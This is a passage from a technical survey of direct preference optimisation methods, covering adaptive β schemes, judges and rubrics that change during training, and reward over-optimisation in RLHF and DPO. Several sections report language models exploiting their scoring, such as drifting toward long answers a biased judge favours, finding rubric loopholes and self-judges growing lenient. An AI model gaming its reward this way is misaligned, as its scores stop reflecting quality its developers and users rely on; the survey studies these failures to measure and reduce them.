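*β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β for each batch and raises it when the margins are large. ε-DPO, by Lee and colleagues, adjusts β for each pair. It estimates how the model would behave if it had trained with a slightly different β. A lower β allows a bigger departure from the reference model, so the algorithm increases the difference between the two models' outputs by a small fraction ε. For a higher β, it reduces the difference by the same fraction.

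It then compares the margins by which the three versions favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. If the margin grows steadily as β falls, the method trains on that pair with $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the margin shrinks steadily as β falls, it uses $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. Otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

This is a small outer level with a fixed rule, in effect scored by how clearly the model separates its own training pairs, with no held-out test. The rule also sets no lower limit on β. With ε at 0.01, β would end up about 145 times smaller if the rule lowered it for every pair over 500 steps, though in practice it raises β for some pairs. With larger values of ε, the KL divergence and the win rate both rose faster.

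The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers.

| Method | What changes | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | 37.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | β, by batch | 38.2 | 43.4 | – |
| TR-DPO, replacing | reference model | 47.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, blending | reference model | 46.8 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
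| ε-DPO | β, by pair | 44.9 | 46.4 | 36.7 |

Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO tends to raise β where margins are small, the opposite of β-DPO. Both methods beat DPO after the length correction, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from how either method chooses which pairs get a higher β.

Other methods leave the main choice to people. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives each pair its own scaling parameter and, in its DPO version, merges that parameter with β. *AdaDPO* (2026) uses a fixed rule to compute a ratio, capped at 2, and multiplies the chosen answer's β by it. Its developers still searched a grid of 16 combinations of base β and learning rate.

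### Why the outer score matters for β

Outer levels that need a gradient usually use the DPO loss on validation pairs as their score, but this loss is poorly suited to choosing β because it depends only on the product of β and $\rho$, the difference between the two log-ratios. For example, the loss is 0.313 both when β is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 10 and when β is 0.01 and $\rho$ is 100, although the second model has shifted the pair's log-odds ten times as far.

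Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, compared two training runs on UltraFeedback, one with a β of 0.01 and the other with a β of 0.02 and half the learning rate. The runs had nearly the same validation loss, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their length-corrected win rates by about 14 points.

The validation loss can also favour either a higher or a lower β, depending on how it is calculated. In another set of runs, the loss was lowest at a β of 0.015, for a model that had changed comparatively little. When Kruzhilov recalculated the loss with β set to 1 for every model, the order reversed and the runs with the smallest β had the lowest loss. An outer level that minimised the original loss would raise β, whereas one that minimised the recalculated loss, which rewards wide margins, would lower β and let the model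 drift further.

Lowering β can improve results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an online DPO experiment in which the smallest β tested, 0.002, gave the highest peak score on a separate "gold" rating that stands in for true quality. The peak was 1122, compared with 357 at a β of 0.1. The KL divergence was about 0.89 at the smaller β and 0.06 at the larger one.

Lowering β does not always increase drift, because it also shrinks the gradients. Using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, Kruzhilov measured a KL divergence per token of 0.54 at a β of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002. At still smaller values, the model barely changed. Adam rescales the gradients, but this did not solve the problem when β was very small.

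The outer score can improve for the wrong reason as the policy drifts from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has a long answer and a short one of equal quality, and both the training labels and the judge behind the outer score favour the long one 60% of the time. Suppose the reference model writes the long answer 10% of the time. Full training brings the margin to the log-odds of the labels, $\log 1.5$, and so multiplies the odds of the long answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

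| β | Odds of the long answer multiplied by | Long answers | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 86% | 57.6% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% | 59.0% |

The win rate rises each time β falls, although the answers are no better. A judge who ignored length would give 50% in every row. An outer level that maximised the biased judge's win rate would keep lowering β, turning a mild preference for length in the labels into a model that almost always writes the long answer.

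The published results contain similar conflicts between scores. TR-DPO beats ε-DPO by about two points on raw win rate but trails it by about three after the length correction. An outer level that selected between the two by raw win rate would have picked TR-DPO, which Lee and colleagues found moved further from the original model than ε-DPO in a separate experiment on dialogue data.

Yang and colleagues tested a version of MetaAPO that also trained on the stored pairs it normally drops. The raw win rate barely changed, at 50.3% compared with 50.2%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 50.4% to 38.4%.

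## Adapting the judge while the model trains

In the methods described so far, the judge's standard stays fixed throughout training. MetaAPO, for example, changes how much a reward model's labels count, but not the labels themselves. Other methods change the judge, or the reward function used in its place, while the model trains, so the second level determines which answer counts as better.

### Fitting a reward to data that it shapes

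RLHF often runs in rounds. Developers train a policy on the current reward function, have people compare the new policy's answers, and refit the reward to those comparisons. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, objected that the refitting step treats the comparisons as given, although the reward determines which policy writes the answers. They argued that the reward and the policy should be solved for together, as a two-level problem. For language models, with the usual KL penalty, it is

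$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \pi_r=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The outer level adjusts the reward function. The inner level trains a policy on that reward, and the outer score measures how well the reward predicts people's choices between the policy's answers.

The outer gradient has two parts. One is the ordinary gradient for fitting a reward to comparisons. The other accounts for how a change in the reward changes the policy, which then produces different answers to compare. Computing this second part requires the inverse Hessian of the policy's training objective, as in implicit differentiation. Chakraborty and colleagues approximated the fully trained policy by running a limited number of policy updates.

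Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program generated the preferences from the true reward and added some human-like mistakes. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. To check for reward hacking, they looked at the robots' behaviour after 500,000 steps. The PARL robot opened the door, while one trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method, got stuck. However, a robot that was only learning more slowly could also look stuck at that point.

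Ignoring the link between reward and data is sometimes harmless. For any pair, the loss is lowest when the reward difference equals the true log-odds, however often the pair appears. With unlimited comparisons and a reward function that can fit them all, the ordinary rounds therefore reach the correct reward. The link matters when data are scarce, or when the reward function cannot fit every comparison and the mix of answers determines where it is inaccurate.

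### SAIL

An inverse Hessian is out of reach for a language model. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoided it with the formula behind DPO, which expresses the reward through the best policy for that reward. Substituting it into the outer level leaves a single objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta\big], \qquad F_\theta=\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

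This is the DPO objective, except that the answers come from the model in training. Its gradient again has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first part is ordinary DPO on new answers. The second changes which answers the model writes, favouring pairs that the model orders correctly by a wide margin at the expense of other pairs. Ding and colleagues see this as encouraging the model to write diverse answers.

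Diversity and quality can conflict because the outer score rewards predictable preferences rather than good answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, 90% of people prefer A to B, the reference model writes each half the time, and β is 1. Ordinary DPO would train the model to write A 90% of the time. Two copies of A can't be ranked, so that pair has a loss of 0.693, while a pair of A and B can have a loss as low as 0.325. Mixed pairs therefore raise $J$, which is highest when the model writes A only about 75% of the time. In practice, SAIL limits this effect by multiplying the second part of the gradient by a small coefficient, 0.2 or 0.3 in the best runs.

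SAIL can also replace the judge with the model's own preferences. Let $u$ be the model's margin for A over B, so that $p=\sigma(u)$ is the probability it gives to A being better. If labels come from this probability, a label for A pushes the margin up by $1-p$ and a label for B pushes it down by $p$. The average push is

$$p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$$

Labels that only repeat the model's own preferences teach it nothing. However, because these labels depend on the model, the gradient gains a third term. This term's average is proportional to $p(1-p)\,u$, so it widens the margin in favour of whichever response the model already prefers. To keep some outside information, SAIL mixes these labels with preferences from the original dataset.

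Ding and colleagues tested three versions on UltraFeedback. The table shows each model's average margin on test pairs and the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged its answer better than the dataset's chosen answer. They measured the extra training time on a smaller model.

| Version | Added answers | Added labels | Extra time | Phi-3: margin | Phi-3: wins | Llama-3-8B: margin | Llama-3-8B: wins |
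|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | – | 3.26 | 34.2 | 3.32 | 39.1 |
| SAIL-DDP | dataset's | model's own | 12% | 3.87 | 40.9 | 4.30 | 36.4 |
| SAIL-DPP | model's own | model's own | 86% | 3.31 | 46.7 | 3.44 | 50.4 |
| SAIL-DPR | model's own | reward model's | 189% | 3.23 | 42.3 | 3.13 | 47.2 |

SAIL-DDP, which relabels existing answers, had the widest margins for both models but won fewer comparisons than DPO on Llama-3, as one would expect if the model's own labels mainly make it more confident. SAIL-DPP did much better, even without an outside judge for its new answers. But on a smaller model, training could become unstable when these answers made up over 30% of the data. Ding and colleagues compared SAIL mainly with DPO on a fixed dataset, so part of the gain may come from training on new answers, which online DPO also does.

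In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which SAIL reliably converges. For a simplified model, they could guarantee a well-behaved objective only near the starting parameters. To address this, they subtracted a penalty proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. With Llama-3-8B, the share of comparisons won rose from 23% to 34%. With Phi-3, it rose from 15% to 30%, but the share lost also rose, from 25% to 30%, and the average score from GPT-4 fell slightly.

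### SELM's exploration term

A reward fitted to comparisons may be accurate for the answers in the data and wrong about everything else. If the policy then writes only what this reward favours, it may never produce the answers that would expose the error. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, proposed an optimistic rule: among rewards that fit the data about equally well, prefer one that promises a high score somewhere. Their method, SELM, starts from

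$$\max_r\; -\mathcal{L}(r)+\alpha\max_\pi\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y')]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the loss for fitting the comparisons and $\alpha$ sets the degree of optimism. The bracket measures how much better than the reference model a policy could do if the reward were right.

The inner problem is the one that DPO solves on paper. Its best policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and putting that policy back into the bracket gives

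$$\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y')]$$

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises both terms equally, so one can choose the constant that makes $Z=1$. The first term is then zero and the reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. What remains is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

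The optimism has become a bonus for moving away from the reference model. Dropping a constant, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Minimising the new term makes the model being trained less likely to give the reference model's answers. SELM trains in rounds and uses the previous round's model as the reference, so the model keeps moving away from its earlier answers. A judge then ranks its new answers, and DPO trains the model on the ranking.

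Zhang and colleagues describe the result as exploration directed at answers with high potential reward. The new term contains no labels, so it lowers the probability of good and bad reference answers alike, and only the DPO loss distinguishes them. The term is also unbounded, because the KL divergence goes to infinity as the probability of any reference answer goes to zero. Its strength, $\alpha$, therefore matters. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001 the model behaved much like one trained with DPO, while large values were less effective.

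Zhang and colleagues made the comparison with DPO demanding by tuning a version of DPO that trained in the same rounds, then using its settings for SELM. A small reward model, PairRM, ranked the answers for both. After three rounds from Zephyr-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.3% for SELM and 22.2% for DPO. From Llama-3-8B, it was 34.7% for SELM and 33.2% for DPO, though DPO reached 33.9% in its best round. SELM had no clear lead in the first two rounds with either model.

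SELM rewards the same KL divergence that Wu and colleagues penalise in SAIL, yet both groups report an improvement. They used different baselines and data, so the results do not show whether moving away from the reference model helps in general.

By the definition used here, PARL has an outer level, but SAIL and SELM do not. Both substitute the policy for the reward, so they train one set of parameters with one loss.

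### Meta-Rewarding

Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University trained the judge with DPO in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They built on the earlier Self-Rewarding method, in which a model scores its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs. That method trains the model to answer but not to judge, so its progress can stall. Meta-Rewarding gives the same model a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own judgements and picks the better one.

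The starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers first fine-tuned on human-ranked answers so that it could act as a judge. They then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, without further human labels:

1. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judged every answer 11 times, each time explaining its reasoning and giving a score out of 5. The average became the answer's score.
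3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer formed a preference pair for training the model to answer.
4. For each prompt, the algorithm also took the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of this answer two at a time, in both orders.
5. An Elo calculation, as used to rate chess players, ranked the judgements. The best and worst formed a preference pair for training the model to judge.
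6. DPO trained the model on both kinds of pair. In the last two rounds it used only the pairs of answers.

The judge favoured long answers, so choosing the highest-scoring answer and rejecting the lowest made answers longer each round. The algorithm therefore treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good, choosing the shortest in a group near the top and rejecting the longest in a group near the bottom. A setting $\rho$ determines how wide these groups are. If scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest scoring at most 4.2. The meta-judge also preferred long judgements, so the researchers dropped pairs in which the winning judgement was too long.

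The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The Self-Rewarding model had the same kind of length control but no judge training.

| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| After judge fine-tuning | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

On Arena-Hard, the initial judge fine-tuning alone raised the score from 20.6% to 24.2%. Four rounds of training then raised it to 29.1% with Meta-Rewarding and 27.3% with Self-Rewarding. On both benchmarks, the fine-tuned model therefore gained more from training on self-judged answers than from Meta-Rewarding's additional judge training.

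Part of the gain credited to judge training may come from the length control. In the last round, Meta-Rewarding set the length-control parameter $\rho$ to 0.4, while the Self-Rewarding result in the table used 0.1. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 increased Self-Rewarding's score slightly, to 35.8%. With no length control in that round, answers averaged 2,212 characters for Meta-Rewarding and 2,063 for Self-Rewarding, so judge training had evidently not removed the preference for longer answers.

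### What happened to the judge

The researchers tested the model's judging separately from its answers. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time and the Self-Rewarding model 53%. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly four points. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

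The judge's scores became more lenient during training. At different stages, the researchers had it score answers from the original Llama-3 model, and the average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 after two rounds. The model that wrote the answers had not changed, so the rise is direct evidence that the judge drifted.

When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge initially preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. Its slight initial preference for higher scores had led DPO to train a judge that gave higher scores, and the same model then served as a more biased meta-judge. Its bias towards whichever judgement came first also grew. The researchers report that these problems held back further improvement, and they stopped training the judge after the second round.

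Rising scores cause harm because they cannot exceed 5. As scores approach that limit, the gaps between answers shrink and chance decides more of the preference pairs. An equal rise in every score would leave the pairs unchanged, because they depend only on which answer scores higher. The judge partly offset the shrinking gaps by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to use whole numbers.

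The answers still improved during this time, according to GPT-4. Replacing the self-judge with a fixed one, the much larger outside reward model Starling-RM-34B, lowered the first-round result from 27.9% to 24.6%. The researchers suspect that Starling-RM-34B favoured long answers.

### Rewriting the scoring instructions

Meta Policy Optimization changes the judge's instructions and leaves its parameters alone. (Its initials are also those of Mirror Preference Optimization, an unrelated method.) Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, designed it to stop a policy from exploiting gaps in a fixed scoring rubric. After every ten training batches, a second language model receives the task, a sample of the policy's answers, their scores and the current rubric. It then takes three steps:

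- It checks whether the scores are accurate and whether the policy has found a loophole.
- For each sampled answer, it proposes a revised rubric, with new criteria, examples or a different scoring range.
- It merges the proposals into one rubric, which the judge uses until the next revision.

The policy trains with PPO, but the rubric could be revised in the same way between rounds of DPO, with the judge using the latest version to label pairs.

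Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to write argumentative essays, with Qwen2.5 models of 32 or 72 billion parameters as judge and rubric writer. Training made one pass through 26,000 prompts, with 40 rubric revisions along the way. GPT-4o then made 10,000 pairwise comparisons of the trained models' essays. The models trained with evolving rubrics ranked above those trained with the initial rubric, an expert's rubric, or one that GPT-4o had refined before training. The judge's size mattered more than the rubric writer's, and the best result came from using the 72-billion-parameter model for both. Kim and colleagues report that the method also works for summarisation, ethical reasoning and mathematics.

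These contests measured which essays GPT-4o preferred. The results support the claim that revising the rubric during training helps, but they do not measure how often the policy exploited a loophole. The training rewards do not measure this either, since a score may be higher under a new rubric only because its scale is longer.

The revisions added criteria and widened scoring ranges, and Kim and colleagues trained on raw scores, so the longer scale may itself have affected the training. In the RLHF objective, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so the later rubrics may have weakened the KL penalty as well as improving the judgements. Rescaling every rubric to the same range would separate the two effects.

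### When a changing judge helps

The argument for changing the judge during training is that the policy keeps adapting to whatever earns a high score. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed judge's scores bunched together as training progressed and gave less guidance. Better criteria alone may not fix this. If a policy starts inventing statistics, for example, a new criterion about evidence may lower the overall score only slightly, whereas a separate penalty can remove any advantage from inventing them. EvoRS can therefore change the criteria, how the judge scores them, and how the scores are combined.

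Every five training steps, an agent looks for a fault in the current judge and proposes several repaired versions. Each version scores the same recent answers as the current judge, so any difference in scores comes from the judge and not from a change in the policy. The algorithm adopts the version that best repairs the fault without changing scores that seemed sound, or keeps the current judge if no version is an improvement.

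Li and colleagues trained with GRPO on creative writing and role-play, and gave every method the same 27-billion-parameter judge. EvoRS improved on the starting policy by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play, and came first under all three judges used for the final tests. Li and colleagues also report less reward hacking than with fixed rubrics. However, the comparison of candidates depends on the agent's diagnosis of what went wrong, so a fault that the agent does not recognise stays in place.

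The argument against adapting the judge is that a judge trained on the policy's output can learn the policy's errors, and without human labels nobody would notice. Meta-Rewarding provides the clearest evidence for this, and the calculation for SAIL's self-labels gives a reason to expect it. The label-free score that PACMR-DPO uses to learn pair weights has a similar weakness, since it rewards consistent mistakes.

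The evidence for the two views comes from different kinds of judge. In Meta-Rewarding, one model wrote the answers, judged them and judged those judgements, so a bias in one role could strengthen the same bias in the others. In Meta Policy Optimization, the judge and rubric writer were far larger than the policy, and their parameters stayed fixed. They could bring in knowledge that the policy lacked, and a person could read each new rubric. Separate models can still have the same biases, but training the policy does not make those biases worse.

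*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward model that scores the evidence a policy extracts from long documents. The reward model is retrained alongside the policy, but only on judgements that agree with the final outcome. The outcome serves as a fixed outside check where answers can be right or wrong, which open-ended chat lacks.

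In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep several reward models fixed, each scoring a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and train a small network to weight these qualities for each prompt. The policy learns by imitating its own highest-scoring answers. One part of the network's loss favours weights that make those answers easier for the policy to produce. The other pulls the weights towards the qualities on which the answers already score highest. With scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the temperature at 1, the target weights would be 73% and 27%. The weights can therefore shift towards what the policy already does well, even though the reward models stay fixed.

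*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* goes furthest in removing outside information. One model writes criteria for each question, and a small frozen judge uses them to rank pairs of responses. The first model is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair correctly. All the pairs come from the policy's own output, without human labels, so the rule for building them determines which ranking counts as correct. Freezing the judge prevents its parameters from drifting but cannot correct a mistake in that rule.

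## Over-optimisation in ordinary direct preference optimisation

DPO can over-optimise without any outer level. Even when the loss, the labels and the reference model are all fixed, a model can get worse while its training loss keeps improving. Any harm or benefit from an outer level is in addition to this effect.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Tracking over-optimisation takes many quality ratings, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the rewards from both the proxy and the gold model.

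They did this with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy reward was almost four times as high, but its gold reward was −0.34. (Single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages.)

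The gold reward follows a simple formula in $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For PPO it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ it is $d\,(a-bd)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative of the PPO formula to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,d$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example:

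| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the model is no better than when it started. Larger proxies mainly had a lower $b$. Reducing $b$ to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.1.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only stopped the model sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Under their assumptions, random noise in the proxy would slow the improvement but not reverse it. Because the gold model defines quality in their experiment,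 it leaves out the error that real labels can introduce by differing from what people want.

### The same pattern in DPO

Rafailov, the first author of the original DPO paper, looked for the same effect with Chittepu and other colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

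For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Where the KL limit was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the exact peak of any one run is uncertain. But the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes, and with a Gemma model on dialogue data.

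IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and over-optimised less, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Its designers had predicted this. But near the start of training IPO behaves like DPO with β doubled, so part of its advantage at equal β may just come from a tighter limit on how far the model moves from the reference.

The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest was the most resistant. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the size of the reward model mattered instead. The two results are compatible because a DPO model supplies its own implied reward, so enlarging it enlarges both the policy and the reward model.

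The formula Gao and colleagues used for PPO also fitted the DPO win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls but don't determine the exact curve.

Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its length-corrected win rates improved, but it still over-optimised, and at low KL divergence it did worse than ordinary DPO. The models were therefore exploiting more than length.

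They also tested whether the falling probability of chosen answers caused over-optimisation. Win rates rose as this probability began to drop and fell only after it had dropped a long way, so a moderate drop is not a sign of over-optimisation.

A newer model gave similar results. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on summaries labelled by a gold reward model. With β at 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30 to 40% of the data.

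### Answers that appear in no pair

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so its over-optimisation needs a different explanation. The main explanation is that each preference pair constrains only the two answers in it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. People prefer A to B 80% of the time, and C is a bad answer that appears in no pair. With β at 1, compare three trained models with the reference:

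| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss on pairs of A and B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Undertrained | 57% | 38% | 5% | 0.592 | 0.02 |
| Well trained | 76% | 19% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| Drifted | 16% | 4% | 80% | 0.500 | 1.95 |

The drifted model writes the bad answer, C, 80% of the time, yet its loss is as low as the well-trained model's because the loss depends only on the ratio of A to B. RLHF's penalty would distinguish the two models because it averages over each model's own answers, and most of the drifted model's answers are C. DPO uses the reference model only for the answers in the dataset, A and B.

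Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under conditions that conflicting preferences can satisfy, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen answers. They also trained a small network with three different losses on a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, although the amounts varied between runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats optimisation beyond the coverage of the preference data as the central risk for such methods.

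Answers missing from the dataset may not fully explain over-optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues in which methods that sample new answers also over-optimised, though less, and data coverage could not convincingly explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues put more weight on how DPO's restraint weakens during training. While the model is close to the reference model, part of the DPO loss approximates the KL penalty. This approximation depends on the preference pairs resembling the model's current answers, so it fails as the model moves away from the reference.

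### Loss, accuracy and win rate

Even the loss on held-out pairs may not reveal that a model's answers are getting worse. Rafailov and colleagues compared each checkpoint's win rate with its loss and with the accuracy of its implied reward (the share of pairs with a positive margin), all measured on held-out data. For DPO and SLiC, loss and accuracy were each at most slightly correlated with win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly correlated with win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

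Held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so answers missing from the training pairs are missing from the held-out pairs too. In the three-answer example, the drifted model would still beat the undertrained one on held-out pairs of A and B.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) showed that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily bring either a higher win rate or a smaller divergence from the reference model. One cause is that the pairs are fixed, but sampling new pairs from the current model would not fully solve the problem, because the loss measures how well the margins predict labels rather than how often the model's answers win. They advise choosing checkpoints by something other than the loss.

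They also tested methods that maximise win rate directly, including RLHF. For these methods, a better training loss did correspond to a higher test win rate. But training was unreliable, with win rates ranging from 34% to 70% depending on the settings, so replacing DPO's loss with such an objective also has a drawback.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied a related measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. Unlike the accuracy of the implied reward, ranking accuracy does not correct for the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was near the reference model, but went in opposite directions once it had moved too far away. A search guided by ranking accuracy could therefore work well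 at first and then favour models with lower win rates.

### Held-out DPO loss as an outer score

These results suggest that an outer level that minimises held-out DPO loss, as MetaPO's does apart from its extra margin term, may not select the best model. They apply most directly when the outer variable is β or the stopping point, because Rafailov and colleagues varied these. In their runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have been the best model only by luck. Holding out more pairs of the same kind would measure the loss more precisely but wouldn't make it a better guide to quality.

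The study did not test outer levels, so the question remains open for other outer variables. Changing β or the length of training mainly changes how far the model moves. Changing the weights of pairs also changes which labels the model learns from, and held-out loss may be a better guide to that. MetaPO's higher win rates are consistent with this, as is the small improvement Driss and colleagues found in tests on reward models when they chose weights by the ordinary loss.

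The missing correlation may also have simpler causes. Kruzhilov's experiments showed that losses at different values of β are not on the same scale, so combining them could hide a correlation that exists at a single β. The difference in scale cannot explain the result for accuracy, which depends only on the sign of each margin. Noise from 256 prompts could hide a weak correlation for either loss or accuracy. A direct test would keep β and the KL divergence fixed, vary only the weights, and compare held-out loss with win rate.

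### χ²-preference optimisation

Some remedies change the inner loss and need no outer level. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for answers the data barely covers. Write $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. DPO's implied reward is $\beta\log u$. Their method, χPO, replaces it with

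$$\beta\,(u+\log u)$$

χPO replaces the $\log u$ in DPO's loss with $u + \log u$, where $u$ is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This corresponds to adding a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which depends on the average of $u$ over the trained model's own answers. Raising $u$ from 10 to 20 adds 0.69 to $\log u$ but 10.69 to $u + \log u$, so a much smaller change in probability produces the same reward under χPO. If rewards differ by at most 1 and β is 0.05, DPO's ideal policy can make an answer up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times likelier than it is under the reference model. For χPO, the limit is about 21 times, up to a constant factor.

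Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example that has four possible answers. In a version with ten preference pairs, the reference model writes a safe answer 50% of the time, each of two rare answers 5% of the time, and a worthless answer the remaining 40%. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe answer, 1 for one rare answer and 0 for the other. There is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward may rank them in the wrong order.

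With β at 0.1, DPO would write the bad rare answer 94% of the time and get an average true reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. χPO would write it 26% of the time and average 0.36. Raising β to about 0.6 would increase DPO's average to 0.34, so most of the gap between the two methods in this small case comes from a badly chosen β. Huang and colleagues proved that in a more elaborate example no β prevents DPO from failing.

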